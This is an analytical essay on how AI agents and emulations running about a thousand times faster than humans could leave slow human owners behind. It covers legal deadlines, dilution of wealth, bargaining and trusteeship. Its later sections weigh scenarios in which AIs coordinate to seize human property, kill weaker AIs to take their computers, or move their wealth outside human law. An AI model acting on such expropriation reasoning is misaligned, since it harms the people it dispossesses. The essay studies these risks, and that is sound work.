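Courts that mostly served ems at k = 1,000 might decide to count deadlines in subjective time. Six years is about 52,600 hours, so a six-year limitation period would end after about 53 calendar hours. If a manager broke a contract at noon on Friday, the client would have to sue by about 5 p.m. on Sunday.

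| Deadline | Ordinary length | Calendar time left, if courts count subjective time | Subjective time, if courts count calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a US federal lawsuit | 21 days | 30 minutes | 57 years |
| Keeping a Californian account active | 3 years | 26 hours | 3,000 years |
| Suing for breach of contract in England | 6 years | 53 hours | 6,000 years |
| Claiming registered land by occupying it in England | 10 years | 88 hours | 10,000 years |

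A retired woman who reads her manager's report every Sunday would be too late to act on more than two-thirds of the week's breaches, even if the report disclosed all of them. If she didn't use her account from Monday morning until Tuesday afternoon, the state could treat it as abandoned. Someone could also sue her and win by default during her lunch break.

Courts already make exceptions that could help a slow human owner. In many places, the limitation period for fraud doesn't start until the victim could have discovered the fraud, and limitation periods don't run while the claimant is a child. Judges could treat human slowness in a similar way, measuring the deadline in calendar time whenever a human makes the claim.

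This would protect her if she had made the contract herself. It would help less if she owned shares in a company that somebody else had cheated, because the right to sue would normally belong to the company. If its managers were ems, a court might apply the 53-hour limit to the company, and the claim could expire before any human shareholder heard of it. The exception would also make humans expensive to deal with, because an em who signed a contract with one could be sued over it for 6,000 subjective years. The em might charge for that risk or refuse to sign.

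The usual arguments for short limitation periods may be weaker among digital minds. An em witness would forget, but a computer record need not fade, and a developer could store an AI agent unchanged and question it years later. A long limitation period would then harm the accuracy of a trial less, but fast defendants would still wait a very long time to find out whether they were safe from a lawsuit.

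### When a court takes centuries

Calendar deadlines have the opposite problem. Suppose one em company sues another in a human court for failing to pay for cooling equipment. The defendant has 57 subjective years to answer. If the judge takes a calendar year to decide, a thousand subjective years pass, and everyone who worked on the contract has retired.

Em companies would therefore want private judges who worked at em speed. Businesses already choose private arbitrators when public courts are too slow, and merchants used similar private arrangements before modern states existed. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that medieval traders kept records of each other's behaviour and formed clubs that could exclude cheats.

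Private courts might benefit human owners by settling their companies' disputes within minutes. An arbitrator's decision normally binds only the parties who agreed to arbitration, and a winner may still need a public court to seize the loser's assets. But a tribunal that controlled digital accounts directly could enforce its own decisions.

A human could then lose money because of a case they weren't part of. For example, a failing company might owe money to a thousand fast lenders and one retired man. The lenders could agree in a private hearing to divide the company's assets, and finish before he has read the first email. He could still sue the company and win, but it would have nothing left to pay him with.

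Bankruptcy law exists partly to prevent such a race. It stops creditors from collecting separately, and in the United States a court can often reverse payments that favoured one creditor in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. If those were calendar days, the court could reopen almost 250 subjective years of transactions, which fast lenders would find intolerable. Counting in subjective days instead would limit the court to roughly the last two hours of calendar time.

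### Contracts that nobody can finish writing

Economists call contracts incomplete because no contract can cover everything that might happen. People in lasting business relationships fill the gaps informally, relying on shared customs and their wish to keep doing business together. Hadfield and Koh call these informal arrangements relational contracts and ask how developers could build AI agents that can take part in them.

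A slow owner would be a poor partner in a relationship that depends on repeat business. An em manager with a five-week career who heard from her once a week would deal with her about five times. The manager would lose little future business by cheating her, unless other clients found out.

Suppose a human landowner has leased land to an em data centre for thirty calendar years at a rent in the ems' currency. On Monday evening the tenant writes that the currency is about to be replaced and offers two ways to convert the rent. She asks a lawyer and accepts one on Thursday evening, but by then eight subjective years have passed for the ems. The offer has expired, the tenant has sold the lease, and the buyer wants to pay in a third currency. If she takes three more days to consider that, she may find that the buyer has merged with another company and nobody there will honour the buyer's proposal.

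If the old rent keeps its full value until the landlord agrees to a change, she loses nothing by delaying, and a tenant who urgently needs the change may offer her a good deal. If the contract counts her silence as consent, the tenant can set the new terms almost alone. Even without a new currency, inflation of 2% per subjective year would halve the value of a fixed rent in about 13 calendar days.

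Slowness can also weaken her when both sides need an agreement. In a model of bargaining that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns making offers, and delay reduces what each gets from a deal. When delays are short, her share of the gain from the deal is roughly

r_f·t_f / (r_f·t_f + r_o·t_o),

where t_o and t_f are the calendar times that she and the fast tenant need to make a counter-offer, and r_o and r_f measure how much a calendar day's delay costs each of them. If she needs a day and the tenant needs 86 seconds, and delay is equally costly for both, she gets about 0.1% of the gain. The tenant can reject her offer and make another almost immediately, whereas each time she rejects one she has to bear a day's delay.

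But if each calendar day of waiting costs the tenant a thousand times as much as it costs her, the two effects cancel and they split the gain equally. This could happen if the tenant's business were losing money every subjective day without a deal. It is less likely if the tenant's main loss is interest on an investment, since both would then lose money at the same rate per calendar day. She could also do better by making one final offer, if the tenant believed she would stick to it.

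### Law that computers could check

Hadfield and Koh argue that AI agents need the kind of legal identity that people and companies have. A US company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and nothing equivalent exists for agents. One option is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for whatever the agent does. This would be a large change, because courts seldom hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. The other option is to let agents be sued in their own names, which would require them to hold assets that a court could seize.

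They also expect agents to need digital institutions to settle disputes, and records that deter cheating. They leave most of the design open, including whether one accidental breach should permanently blacklist an agent. Agents might erase or falsify their records. In a model they cite, cooperation always breaks down when long-lived participants can manipulate their records, but it can survive when participants live for a moderate time.

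*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific system. A registry would link each AI agent and data asset to an identified legal person. Contracts and other legal instruments would be written partly in a form that software can check while the agent is acting, and they could incorporate the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. A "legal kill switch" would allow an agent's authority to be withdrawn. The paper argues that ordinary courts answer questions about agents slowly and only after the event, and that property systems shared by people and machines will need such infrastructure.

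The automatic check is the most useful part for a slow owner. If her shares could not be sold without her signature, software could block an unauthorised sale while she slept, without her having to notice it or sue anyone. She could also use a reliable registry to find out who was responsible for an agent that had harmed her, and lasting records would make it easier to prove a claim years later.

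But the check would enforce whatever terms and laws applied at the time. If her lease treated a subjective month of silence as consent, the software would approve the new rent after 43 calendar minutes. Knowing whom to sue wouldn't help much if that company had spent its assets long before a human court reached a judgment. The proposals would do more to make fast trade orderly than to protect slow owners, unless somebody added rules such as setting a minimum reply time in calendar days and treating silence as refusal. Identity and records aren't enough to protect an owner. Schwab had an account in Peters's name, but he still lost his shares because California treated three years of inactivity as abandonment.

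## Losing wealth without losing any legal right

An owner can answer every letter, win every lawsuit and still end up with a tiny part of the economy. Millidge, who doubts that owning capital would keep people in charge, starts from a favourable case in which people own everything when the AI economy begins and nobody uses force. In each round of growth, a little of the wealth goes to newcomers, such as AI agents that have founded companies of their own. The newcomers invest what they have gained, and in the next round people lose a little more. If the leak is ℓ per round, the share that people still own after n rounds is

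share = (1 − ℓ)^n.

With a leak of 1%, people own 37% of the economy after 100 rounds and about 0.004% after 1,000.

So the length of a round matters a great deal, and Millidge doesn't define it.

| One round is | Rounds per calendar year | Share left after a year, 1% leak | Share left after a year, 10% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1 | 99% | 90% |
| A doubling of Hanson's economy | 12 | 89% | 28% |
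| A 25-year generation at k = 1,000 | 40 | 67% | 1.5% |
| A subjective year at k = 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.004% | practically nothing |

Millidge expects owners to lose share faster when the economy grows faster, so it is probably best to measure the loss per doubling. Even the estimate that people still own 89% after a year may be too low, because half of the wealth at the end of a doubling already existed at the start. If newcomers take 1% of only the new half, people still own 94% after a year.

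But Millidge picked 1% to show that even a tiny loss compounds. He thinks established owners today probably capture less than half of new value. If their share of wealth halved with every doubling of the economy, it would fall to 1/4,096 of its original size after a year, or 12 doublings, in Hanson's economy.

### Why some of the gains escape

Growth can change what capital is. Before the Industrial Revolution it was mostly farmland. Factories and railways then earned much more than farmland, and men who had started with far less wealth than the landowners overtook them. In an AI economy the best investment might be computing power, AI systems or something that doesn't exist yet. People who own the old kind of capital have to sell it to buy the new kind, and slow owners may sell after the price has fallen.

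An owner who buys an index fund to avoid guessing which companies will succeed can still miss much of the growth in a technological revolution. Index funds mostly hold companies that are already large, while much of the growth comes from new ones. Even today, no fund owns a piece of every start-up in Silicon Valley. Some of the best new firms also need so little outside money that they never have to sell shares. A mill owner, for example, might borrow a small sum to start, then build his second mill from the profits of the first.

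Millidge argues that human owners would lose some value to AI firms even if they acted together as a monopoly. Suppose they offer to lend $100 to each of three AI firms, whose projects will return 12%, 20% and 30%. If the owners knew these returns, they could charge each firm the full amount and collect all $62. If they don't know and have to set one interest rate, they earn the most at 20%. The weakest firm then doesn't borrow, the owners earn $40, and the strongest firm keeps $10, which it can invest without asking anyone.

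This last step assumes that the AI firm can own money. If it were itself somebody's property, the $10 would go to its owner.

### Dilution in the stock market

Shareholders have long lost relative wealth in this way. Bernstein and Arnott (2003) found in *Earnings Growth* that dividends and earnings per share in the United States grew about two percentage points a year more slowly than the economy. Total company profits kept pace with the economy, but part of them went to the owners of new companies and newly issued shares. For every share that existed in 1926, there were about 5.5 by the end of 2001. Someone who owned the whole market in 1926 and bought nothing afterwards would have owned 18% of it by then.

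In 16 countries over the twentieth century, dividends grew an average of 3.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy. The gap was 2.3 points in countries that escaped serious war damage and 4.1 in those that had to rebuild. Bernstein and Arnott suggest that fast technical change might have the same effect as war, because it makes factories worthless "as surely as bombs and bullets".

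The American economy doubled about every twenty years, so with a gap of two percentage points a year, shareholders lost about a third of their share each time it doubled. If they lost the same fraction per doubling in Hanson's economy, they would have 0.8% of their original share left after one calendar year.

The rate at which new shares dilute existing shareholders varies. MSCI's *Every Share Counts* (2025) reports that between 2002 and 2025 companies in its American index bought back more shares than they issued, while shareholders in China and Saudi Arabia kept being diluted. But Research Affiliates' *Are Buybacks An Oasis Or A Mirage?* (2015) estimates that dilution in the United States was 1.8% in 2014, close to the average since 1935. The figures may differ because one comes from an index and the other covers the whole market. Neither would include growth in firms that never sell shares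 to the public. According to Trammell, private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

Issuing new shares doesn't always hurt existing shareholders. The company receives money for the shares, and if it invests that money well, each existing share may be worth more than before.

### Did industrialisation ruin the aristocracy?

Millidge's main historical evidence is the landed aristocracy. When the Industrial Revolution began, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the government. Within one or two centuries they were at best a minor force, even in countries where nobody overthrew them.

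British records support only part of this story. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, searched for the estate values of all 4,014 hereditary peers (holders of inherited titles such as duke or earl) who died in that period, and found 3,074. Historians had usually dated the peers' decline from the 1870s, when cheap imported food began to ruin British farming. Farmland lost almost two-thirds of its value by the early twentieth century. Yet the peers' average wealth, adjusted for inflation, rose and roughly kept pace with national income per person.

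Bond and Morton infer that many peers had already moved money out of land and into other investments. The records don't list what each peer owned, so this is a guess, but it fits the lack of any link between peers' wealth and land prices.

The peers' wealth fell in the twentieth century. Those who inherited their titles just after 1920, when the top rate of inheritance tax doubled to 40%, left nearly £10 million less on average, in 2018 money, than the earlier trend implied. But the rich as a whole also lost much of their share of British wealth, with the richest 1% going from about 70% around 1900 to less than 20% in the early 1980s. War and taxation therefore explain the peers' losses better than any failure to understand factories.

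This evidence against Millidge is weaker than it looks. It begins in 1858, when Britain had been industrialising for generations, so it misses the period when manufacturers first overtook landowners. It also leaves out wealth held in trusts. The British peerage was a tiny, very rich group, whereas nobles made up several per cent of the population in Hungary and Spain.

*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), an earlier article from the same research, finds that businessmen who received new titles were much richer than the old landed peers, and that their entry into the peerage hid a decline in aristocratic wealth between the wars.

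If the peers did escape the farming crisis by changing their investments, they had about twenty years to do it. In Hanson's economy, the growth that now takes twenty years would take about six weeks.

### Richer with a smaller share

By the 1980s the peers' wealth was recovering, and according to *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* it eventually returned to Victorian levels after inflation. But it was still a smaller multiple of what other people had than in Victorian times, because everyone else could now buy far more.

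Let r be an owner's yearly return, s the fraction of her wealth that she spends each year, and g the growth rate of the economy. Her wealth grows by about r − s. She gets richer while being diluted if

0 < r − s < g.

American shares returned 6.7% a year after inflation in the twentieth century, while the economy grew by 3.3% a year. If an investor spent 5% of her wealth each year, it grew by 1.7% a year, more slowly than the economy. If she spent 3%, it grew faster than the economy. In Japan, returns and growth were both 4.2%, so investors fell behind the economy if they spent anything.

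At Hanson's speed, an owner could lose nearly all her share of the economy and still get much richer. If she lost a third of her share each time the economy doubled, she would have 0.8% of it left after a year, but the economy would be 4,096 times as large. Her $10,000 would have become about $320,000. She would get poorer only if she lost more than half her share with each doubling.

Whether $320,000 would make her better off depends on prices. Manufactured goods might become very cheap. But if the richest buyers kept spending the same fraction of their wealth on something in fixed supply, such as land beside a river, its price would also rise about 4,096-fold, and she could afford less than 1% as much of it as before. Someone who owned a house and garden outright would be safer than a tenant with the same savings. Trammell estimates that only about 5% of world income today goes to natural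 resources, so this may not be a large problem at first, but it could become one if the AI economy started to run short of land or energy.

Matthew Barnett, who argues for giving AIs legal rights, thinks people often confuse a loss of share with a loss of wellbeing. In the discussion under his post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he compares AIs to immigrants. Immigration reduces the natives' share of votes and income, but both groups can end up better off if they trade. Barnett calls this a benign form of disempowerment, in contrast to a foreign army taking over by force. He expects that people could still have a comfortable retirement, and for him that would be enough to make creating such AIs worthwhile.

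The person Barnett was answering accepted much of this, and said he was mainly worried about AIs that seize power by breaking the law. Barnett's distinction is useful, but I would not treat the two cases as entirely separate.

 

Natives who become a small minority can later be outvoted on their own property, and people with 0.8% of the world's wealth would struggle to resist anyone who decided to take it.

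### Losing races on the London Stock Exchange

Slow owners may also lose money each time they trade. When share prices jump in Chicago, related shares in London stay on offer at the old price for a moment, and the fastest traders race to buy them before the sellers can cancel. Ordinary market records show who won such a race but not who else was in it. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to buy or cancel. The messages cover 43 trading days in 2015 and the 350 largest companies.

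Trading firms raced each other about 537 times a day, or about once a minute, in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the runner-up by five to ten millionths of a second, and six firms won 82% of the races. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other investors about 0.005% of the value of each trade, or 50p on £10,000. Across the world's stock markets, that comes to around $5 billion a year. They conclude that ordinary households needn't worry about this cost when they save for retirement.

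The cost would probably stay small for an owner who seldom trades. Suppose she owns shares in 100 companies and has to replace three a day, as she might if companies disappeared in step with Hanson's monthly doublings. Over a year she would buy shares worth about eleven times her portfolio, and the races would cost her roughly 0.05% of the portfolio's value. But if her manager bought and sold the whole portfolio once per subjective week at k = 1,000, he would trade it 52,000 times in a calendar year. At a cost of 0.005% each time, she would lose 93% of her money.

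She could lose far more on things that trade slowly. When savings double every month, a fair price on Monday is about 2% too low by Tuesday. If she offers a building at a fixed price for a week, a fast buyer can wait until the last minute and get it for 15% less than it is worth. If the value falls instead, the buyer doesn't have to buy.

### Why patient investors might gain share

In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel expect almost the opposite of what Millidge does. They argue that once AI can do all the work, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the start, or to their heirs, and specifically to those who save the most and take the right amount of risk.

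The right amount is close to the one given by the Kelly rule, which maximises the average logarithm of wealth. For example, if a bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it, someone who stakes 20% of her money each time will gain about 2% per bet in the long run. Someone who stakes 40% will slowly lose money, even though every bet is in her favour. If everybody saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, those who follow the rule eventually own almost all the wealth.

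Today, new founders keep interrupting this process because they own much of what they build. Trammell and Patel expect these interruptions to stop when "the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital", which rich families can own and leave to their children. Millidge imagines the same AI entrepreneurs as independent agents who keep their profits, and most of the disagreement comes from this difference.

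Millidge also disagrees with Trammell and Patel about who can invest in the best new firms. Millidge thinks established owners in general will miss much of the growth, while Trammell and Patel think the very rich will invest early and small savers won't. On either view, a retired teacher with an index fund loses some of her share of total wealth, either to AIs, as Millidge expects, or to richer people.

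Trammell and Patel's forecast also needs capital to stay profitable however much of it there is. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that returns may fall as machines become plentiful, and that fast progress makes last year's machines obsolete, so owners would have to spend much of their income on replacements. AI chips already lose about 30% of their value a year, according to a figure Trammell and Patel themselves cite. Their forecast also assumes no heavy taxes on wealth, which the British peers did face. They would like governments to tax capital, because they think inequality would otherwise have no limit.

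The speed gap could help human savers here. Albrecht assumes that people want a return of perhaps 3% to 5% a year before they will save instead of spend. In Hanson's economy, an em running 1,000 times as fast as a human would see its wealth grow by only about 0.8% per subjective year. An em as impatient as we are would have little reason to save at that rate, but a human whose money doubled every month would gladly save.

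But a few patient ems or AIs would be enough to undo this advantage. An AI doesn't have to want a holiday or a bigger house, and Trammell and Patel note that AIs may find it easier than people to commit to a plan. An AI with a legal right to keep its earnings could reinvest all of them for a thousand subjective years, and its wealth could outgrow that of any human family that spent some of its income. If the law treated every AI as property, those earnings would belong to the AI's owner.

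## Whether fast agents have reason to respect slow owners

People with a tiny share of a vast economy could still live well, as long as nobody took that share. They would be too weak to defend it by force, so keeping it would depend on whether the agents who could take it had their own reasons not to.

Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, that fast agents might have reason to respect slow owners. Most of the two dozen experts at a workshop he had just attended agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had missed the larger point. He compared humanity to someone choosing a country to retire in, who would look for low prices, people she liked and protection from theft rather than study surveys of what its people believe. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, he argued, humanity will likewise have few skills to offer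 and will mainly need robots that obey the law.

His hope depends on robots keeping the peace with people by the same law they use among themselves. Robots would need some law to settle their own disputes over machines, energy and contracts, whatever they thought of humans. If the same rules protected everyone, a robot that wanted to take humans' property would have to weaken rules that it also relied on.

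The case that matters most here is one in which robots keep the law because it is useful to them, so nobody has to build obedience in. A commenter under the post missed this case when objecting that if engineers can make robots obey the law, they can presumably give them other good values too. But Hanson doesn't explain why robots in this case would want the same law for humans as for themselves, and his later account of ems gives some reason to doubt that they would. Each em would belong to a clan made up of all the copies of one person, and Hanson suggests that clans may negotiate the rules for disputes between them. Human owners would have no clan to speak for them, except for the few who had provided the scans.

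### Slow retirees as allies

Hanson counts retired ems as allies of human owners, since a war or revolution among fast ems could wipe out both groups' savings. Working ems would also have reason to protect retirees' savings. An em at k = 1,000 with fifty subjective years of work left will retire in about 18 calendar days. If it helps rob today's retirees, the ems still working when it retires might follow its example and rob it.

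However, Hanson expects most ems to be copies that are made for one short task and then end. These copies would never retire, though they might care about clan members who would. The alliance could also break down if working ems don't count humans as retirees. They could protect retired ems, who are copies of themselves or their colleagues, and still rob humans, who own far more per head and occupy most of the land outside the em cities. Having retired ems around would protect humans only if the two groups' property were hard to separate, for instance because both had savings in the same funds.

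### Alaska and War Communism

AI agents may have no retirees and no human relatives, but Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that they could still have reason to respect human property. He would let AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure. An AI that helped expropriate humans would then have to worry that it might be next. Even if nobody took its own assets, it would find less to buy, because other AIs would stop working and investing once they feared theft.

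Assadi illustrates this with Alaska, where everything that doesn't belong to the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Some Americans would object out of sympathy for Alaskans. But Assadi thinks the main reason nobody tries is that taking everything from one state would destroy trust in property everywhere else.

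His main historical example is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so we can't blame the whole collapse on the seizures. The Bolsheviks also attacked nearly everybody's property at once, whereas fast agents might take only what humans own.

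Seizures from a single group have had milder effects on everyone else. After Henry VIII's government took the monasteries, the Crown went on to take the chantries, as Assadi's argument would predict. But it didn't then seize ordinary landowners' property, and many of them bought monastic land. The United States also took most of the Cherokee's land without making settlers afraid for their own farms. Assadi replies that breaking treaties with the Cherokee was still a mistake, because other tribes learned not to trust American offers and costly wars followed. That distrust mattered because the government still had other tribes to negotiate with. Agents who had already taken everything humans owned might have only each other left to reassure.

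### Small gains for everyone, large gains for a few

Hanson's growth rate allows a rough comparison, which Assadi doesn't make, between the gains from theft and the damage. Suppose people own 0.8% of the em economy, as they might after a year of steady dilution. If ems took all of it, they would gain about as much as they would from eight hours of ordinary growth. If the theft frightened investors enough to slow growth by 1% for five weeks, ems as a whole would lose about as much as they had gained.

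A small group of thieves would face different incentives. If the group owned 1% of the economy and took everything humans had, its wealth would rise by 80%, but it would bear only about 1% of the damage to growth. The other ems would have good reason to stop the group, but they would have to act in time.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, quote a historian's account of how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent, took all their assets, and spent the money on finding more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. So the seizures damaged trade in general, much as Assadi would expect. But the king and the nobility could do little to stop them, and the Inquisition had no reason to stop because it kept the money.

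### Today's workers, tomorrow's idle owners

In the interview, Assadi imagines a future with three grades of AI, all more capable than people, ranked from A, the weakest, to C, the best. All three do useful work, while humans do none and live on what they own. Assadi argues that if the B and C AIs proposed to take the humans' property, the A AIs would object because they would be next to lose theirs.

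Daniel Filan, the host, doubted that fast AIs would respect slow human owners, because they could distinguish between those who do useful work and those who don't. The A AIs contribute something, so the other AIs would have a reason to keep them, and cutting off the humans wouldn't threaten the A AIs. Alaska differs because Alaskans work, invest and would fight back. Americans in other states can also easily imagine being in their place.

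Assadi replied that the A AIs won't be useful forever. If progress continues, better models will eventually do the same work more cheaply, and the A AIs will then be in the same position as the humans, idle but with savings. A rule that lets useful agents rob those who are no longer useful would be bad for anyone who expects to stop being useful later.

This reply works only if AIs expect to become obsolete, and Filan suggested two ways they might avoid obsolescence. The first was that developers might upgrade an AI's mind indefinitely, which is harder with a human brain. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded too, perhaps as emulations. Filan's second suggestion was that progress might end, leaving a best possible kind of AI that nothing could replace. Assadi thought that was far off, and that changing fashions could make even a perfect engineer redundant.

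They also discussed a case in which AIs that could never become obsolete do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do the rest. The weaker AIs might go on strike if the stronger ones robbed humans, since they would expect to be robbed next. Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers, which makes conquest more tempting than it is for human armies. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first. He added that some simple jobs may always suit small, cheap AIs, in which case the conquerors would have to build new ones.

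Human behaviour gives reason to doubt that agents will treat the weak well in order to set an example. Filan observed that humans eat pigs even though future AIs could one day treat humans the same way. Assadi replied that pigs don't respect any rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how AIs will treat them, whereas every AI will know that better ones are coming. But people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and Filan believes that most of them still eat meat. Assadi, who used to be a vegetarian, said the argument might be a reason to become one again.

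### Protecting AIs' property but not people's

Assadi accepts that AIs could settle on another arrangement if it were less burdensome for them than keeping the present one, and he considers three alternatives. If one AI became stronger than everyone else combined, it would have no other owners to reassure and could take everything. AIs that were far better than people at making and enforcing agreements might recognise only each other's property. Or AIs in general might protect only AIs' property.

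Assadi thinks a runaway improvement in software, which could produce the single dominant AI, has only a 5–10% chance of happening. Against the second alternative, he argues that AIs will still need property rights because even perfectly rational agents conceal information and struggle to bind their future selves. He also compares Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man may never understand Amazon's software or corporate structure, yet Amazon doesn't seize his cart. Assadi adds the condition that the two "originated in the same system of property rights". By contrast, the British settlers who destroyed Tasmanian society had never shared a legal system with the Tasmanians.

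The ice cream seller also benefits from courts and police that Amazon doesn't control. If Amazon ran the courts, his safety would depend much more on whether Amazon's own property needed the same protection.

Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans, because most obvious dividing lines don't lead to war and because people and AIs will work together in the same organisations. He thinks denying AIs rights would sharpen the division, since AIs would then share a grievance.

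In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AIs may well respect each other's property but not people's. If AIs can own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all the capital even while human rights remain in force. If people lost their wealth too slowly for the AIs' liking, he would expect the AIs to coordinate and take it. He adds that this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth but little other power.

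Others reject the idea that human title deeds would matter. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about superintelligent AI, compares relying on them to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit describes two stages of wishful thinking. People first tell themselves that their labour will always be valuable, then give that up but assume that private property will stay sacred. His *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* argues more generally that economists tend to assume a few numbers will change while the structure of society stays the same.

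Yudkowsky's comparison of AIs to the sea works against anyone who thinks a deed protects its owner by itself, but Assadi doesn't think that. Unlike the sea, his AIs have property of their own to worry about. Mowshowitz's objection is harder to answer because he grants that AIs need property rights and asks only why those rights must include people. Assadi's answer depends on AIs finding it more natural to limit property rights to whoever is useful today than to limit them to AIs. If they limited the rights to AIs, as in Mowshowitz's objection, an obsolete AI would still be safe.

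Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Assadi also expects wars and revolutions, so a rentier's risk of ruin would be higher than either figure.

### When people still have something to sell

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, but their argument relies on continued trade between AIs and people. In their model, people and AIs each gain by attacking first, so both sides attack even though peace would be better for both. A successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 points. If AIs can make enforceable contracts, each round of honest trade gives each side 3 points, so after 1,667 rounds trade has earned more than an attack would have.

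The model works only if people have something that AIs want. AIs could buy land and other resources, but once they had bought them, human labour would have to remain worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think it could, even if AIs were better at everything. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for more valuable work. This would fail if the AI were short of energy, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein conclude that if people had nothing left to offer, AIs would again do best by seizing what people own. A pure rentier is in that position, so the argument would protect her only if other people were still working.

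A speed gap weakens the case for trade even before labour loses its value. The paper leaves out discounting, the tendency to value a gain less the later it comes, and says that including it would generally only require more rounds. But suppose the two sides trade once a calendar day and the AI values gains 1% less for each year of waiting. At human speed, an endless series of trades is worth about 110,000 points to the AI, far more than an attack. At k = 1,000, if it counts subjective years, nearly three of them pass between trades and the whole series is worth about 110 points. The AI would do better to attack, however many rounds remained. The points are only illustrative, and billions of trades a day would be worth much more than one a day, but this speed gap would still reduce the value of any such series about a thousandfold.

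### More idle owners, but a longer wait

Assadi and his critics don't consider how a speed gap would affect the fear of being next. The gap should help people in one way, because fast agents finish their careers sooner in calendar time, so there would soon be many more idle owners. Suppose the number of ems doubles every month, and each one works for a subjective century, then retires and goes on living.

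| Speed-up factor (k) | Calendar length of a career | Share of ems already retired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 44% |
| 10,000 | 4 days | 92% |

At k = 100, almost no ems would be living on their savings as human owners do, but at k = 1,000 nearly half would. The real share would be lower because so many copies end without retiring, and retired ems who had earned little more than their running costs might own very little. Still, the more idle owners there are, the harder it is to take all their property without a fight.

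For AI agents the effect could go the other way. If better models depended mainly on slow work such as building chip factories, an AI might stay useful for one calendar year however fast it thought. At k = 1,000, that year would be a thousand subjective years. If the AI cared 1% less about a loss for each subjective year of delay, it would give the danger it faced once obsolete less than a twenty-thousandth of its full weight. If fast minds could design their own replacements, obsolescence might come after a subjective century instead, and the danger would get about 37% of its full weight. So speed strengthens Assadi's reply if progress speeds up with thought, but weakens it if progress has to wait for factories. Either way, agents would have an immediate reason for restraint if a theft made others stop investing at once.

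### A bargain that each generation has to renew

State pensions depend on a similar bargain. Workers support the old partly because they expect younger workers to support them later. The arrangement can continue indefinitely only if each new generation joins it, and the newest members have the least to lose if it ends. At k = 1,000, forty generations would have to decide whether to join within one calendar year. If a generation expected later ones to take its property regardless, it would gain nothing by respecting the property of earlier ones.

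The end of progress, which Filan and Assadi treated as remote, would also come sooner in calendar time. If finding the best possible AI took 10,000 subjective years of research, it could happen within ten calendar years, well within a human retirement. The last generation of AIs would have no successors to fear, so it might see little point in restraint. The generation before it could foresee this and might see little point in restraint either. Uncertainty about when progress would end could stop this reasoning from spreading back through earlier generations, since each would have to allow for the chance that another was coming.

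Some people think a fast transition would protect property. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, an online essay sceptical that people's property claims will survive superintelligence, argues that money may keep its value partly because "nobody has time to change" the system while AI is taking over. Another replies that newly powerful elites have often used technological upheavals to overthrow the old ones. The argument about time applies mainly to people, because agents at k = 1,000 would have 83 subjective years in a calendar month.

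Fast agents could build a property system of their own while they work alongside people. Assadi counts on AI arriving slowly, so that AIs work with people long enough to come to depend on human institutions. But ten calendar years of working together would give agents at k = 1,000 ten thousand subjective years to become dependent or to develop alternatives. They might start with private courts for quick disputes, then add their own currency and property register, each for good commercial reasons and without any plan to rob anyone. By the time people noticed, the AIs' property might no longer depend on human law, so expropriating humans would not make it less secure.

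The change could be quick for humans even if it were gradual for the AIs. If 1% of the wealth the AIs still held under human law moved to the new system each subjective year, 37% would be left after five calendar weeks and practically none after a calendar year. Human owners would be safer if their own shares were also in the new register, under the same rules as everyone else's, but the AIs would have to decide whether to let them in.

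## Delegation to fast agents and rules that impose delay

An owner whose shares are in a fast property system still has to keep up with it. She could hire a representative that thinks as fast as the other participants and can read notices, vote, sue and bargain for her. Or she could rely on rules that make the faster participants wait while she does those things herself.

### A trustee with 83 years between instructions

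A retired woman might give her savings to an AI trustee running at k = 1,000 and ask for a report on the first of each month. In one page of instructions, she tells it to keep half the money in shares, avoid large risks, pay her $4,000 a month and make no investments in weapons. The trustee then acts for 83 subjective years before it hears from her again.

On the fourth of the month, after nine subjective years, the ems replace their main currency, and the trustee has to decide what $4,000 now means. By the fifteenth, most companies have stopped issuing shares and sell ten-year leases on computing power instead. On the twenty-third, a buyer offers twice the market price for everything in the trust if the woman gives up her right to sue in a human court. The offer expires in 40 calendar minutes, or four subjective weeks, and her page of instructions doesn't mention courts. The trustee decides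 all three matters before she opens the next report.

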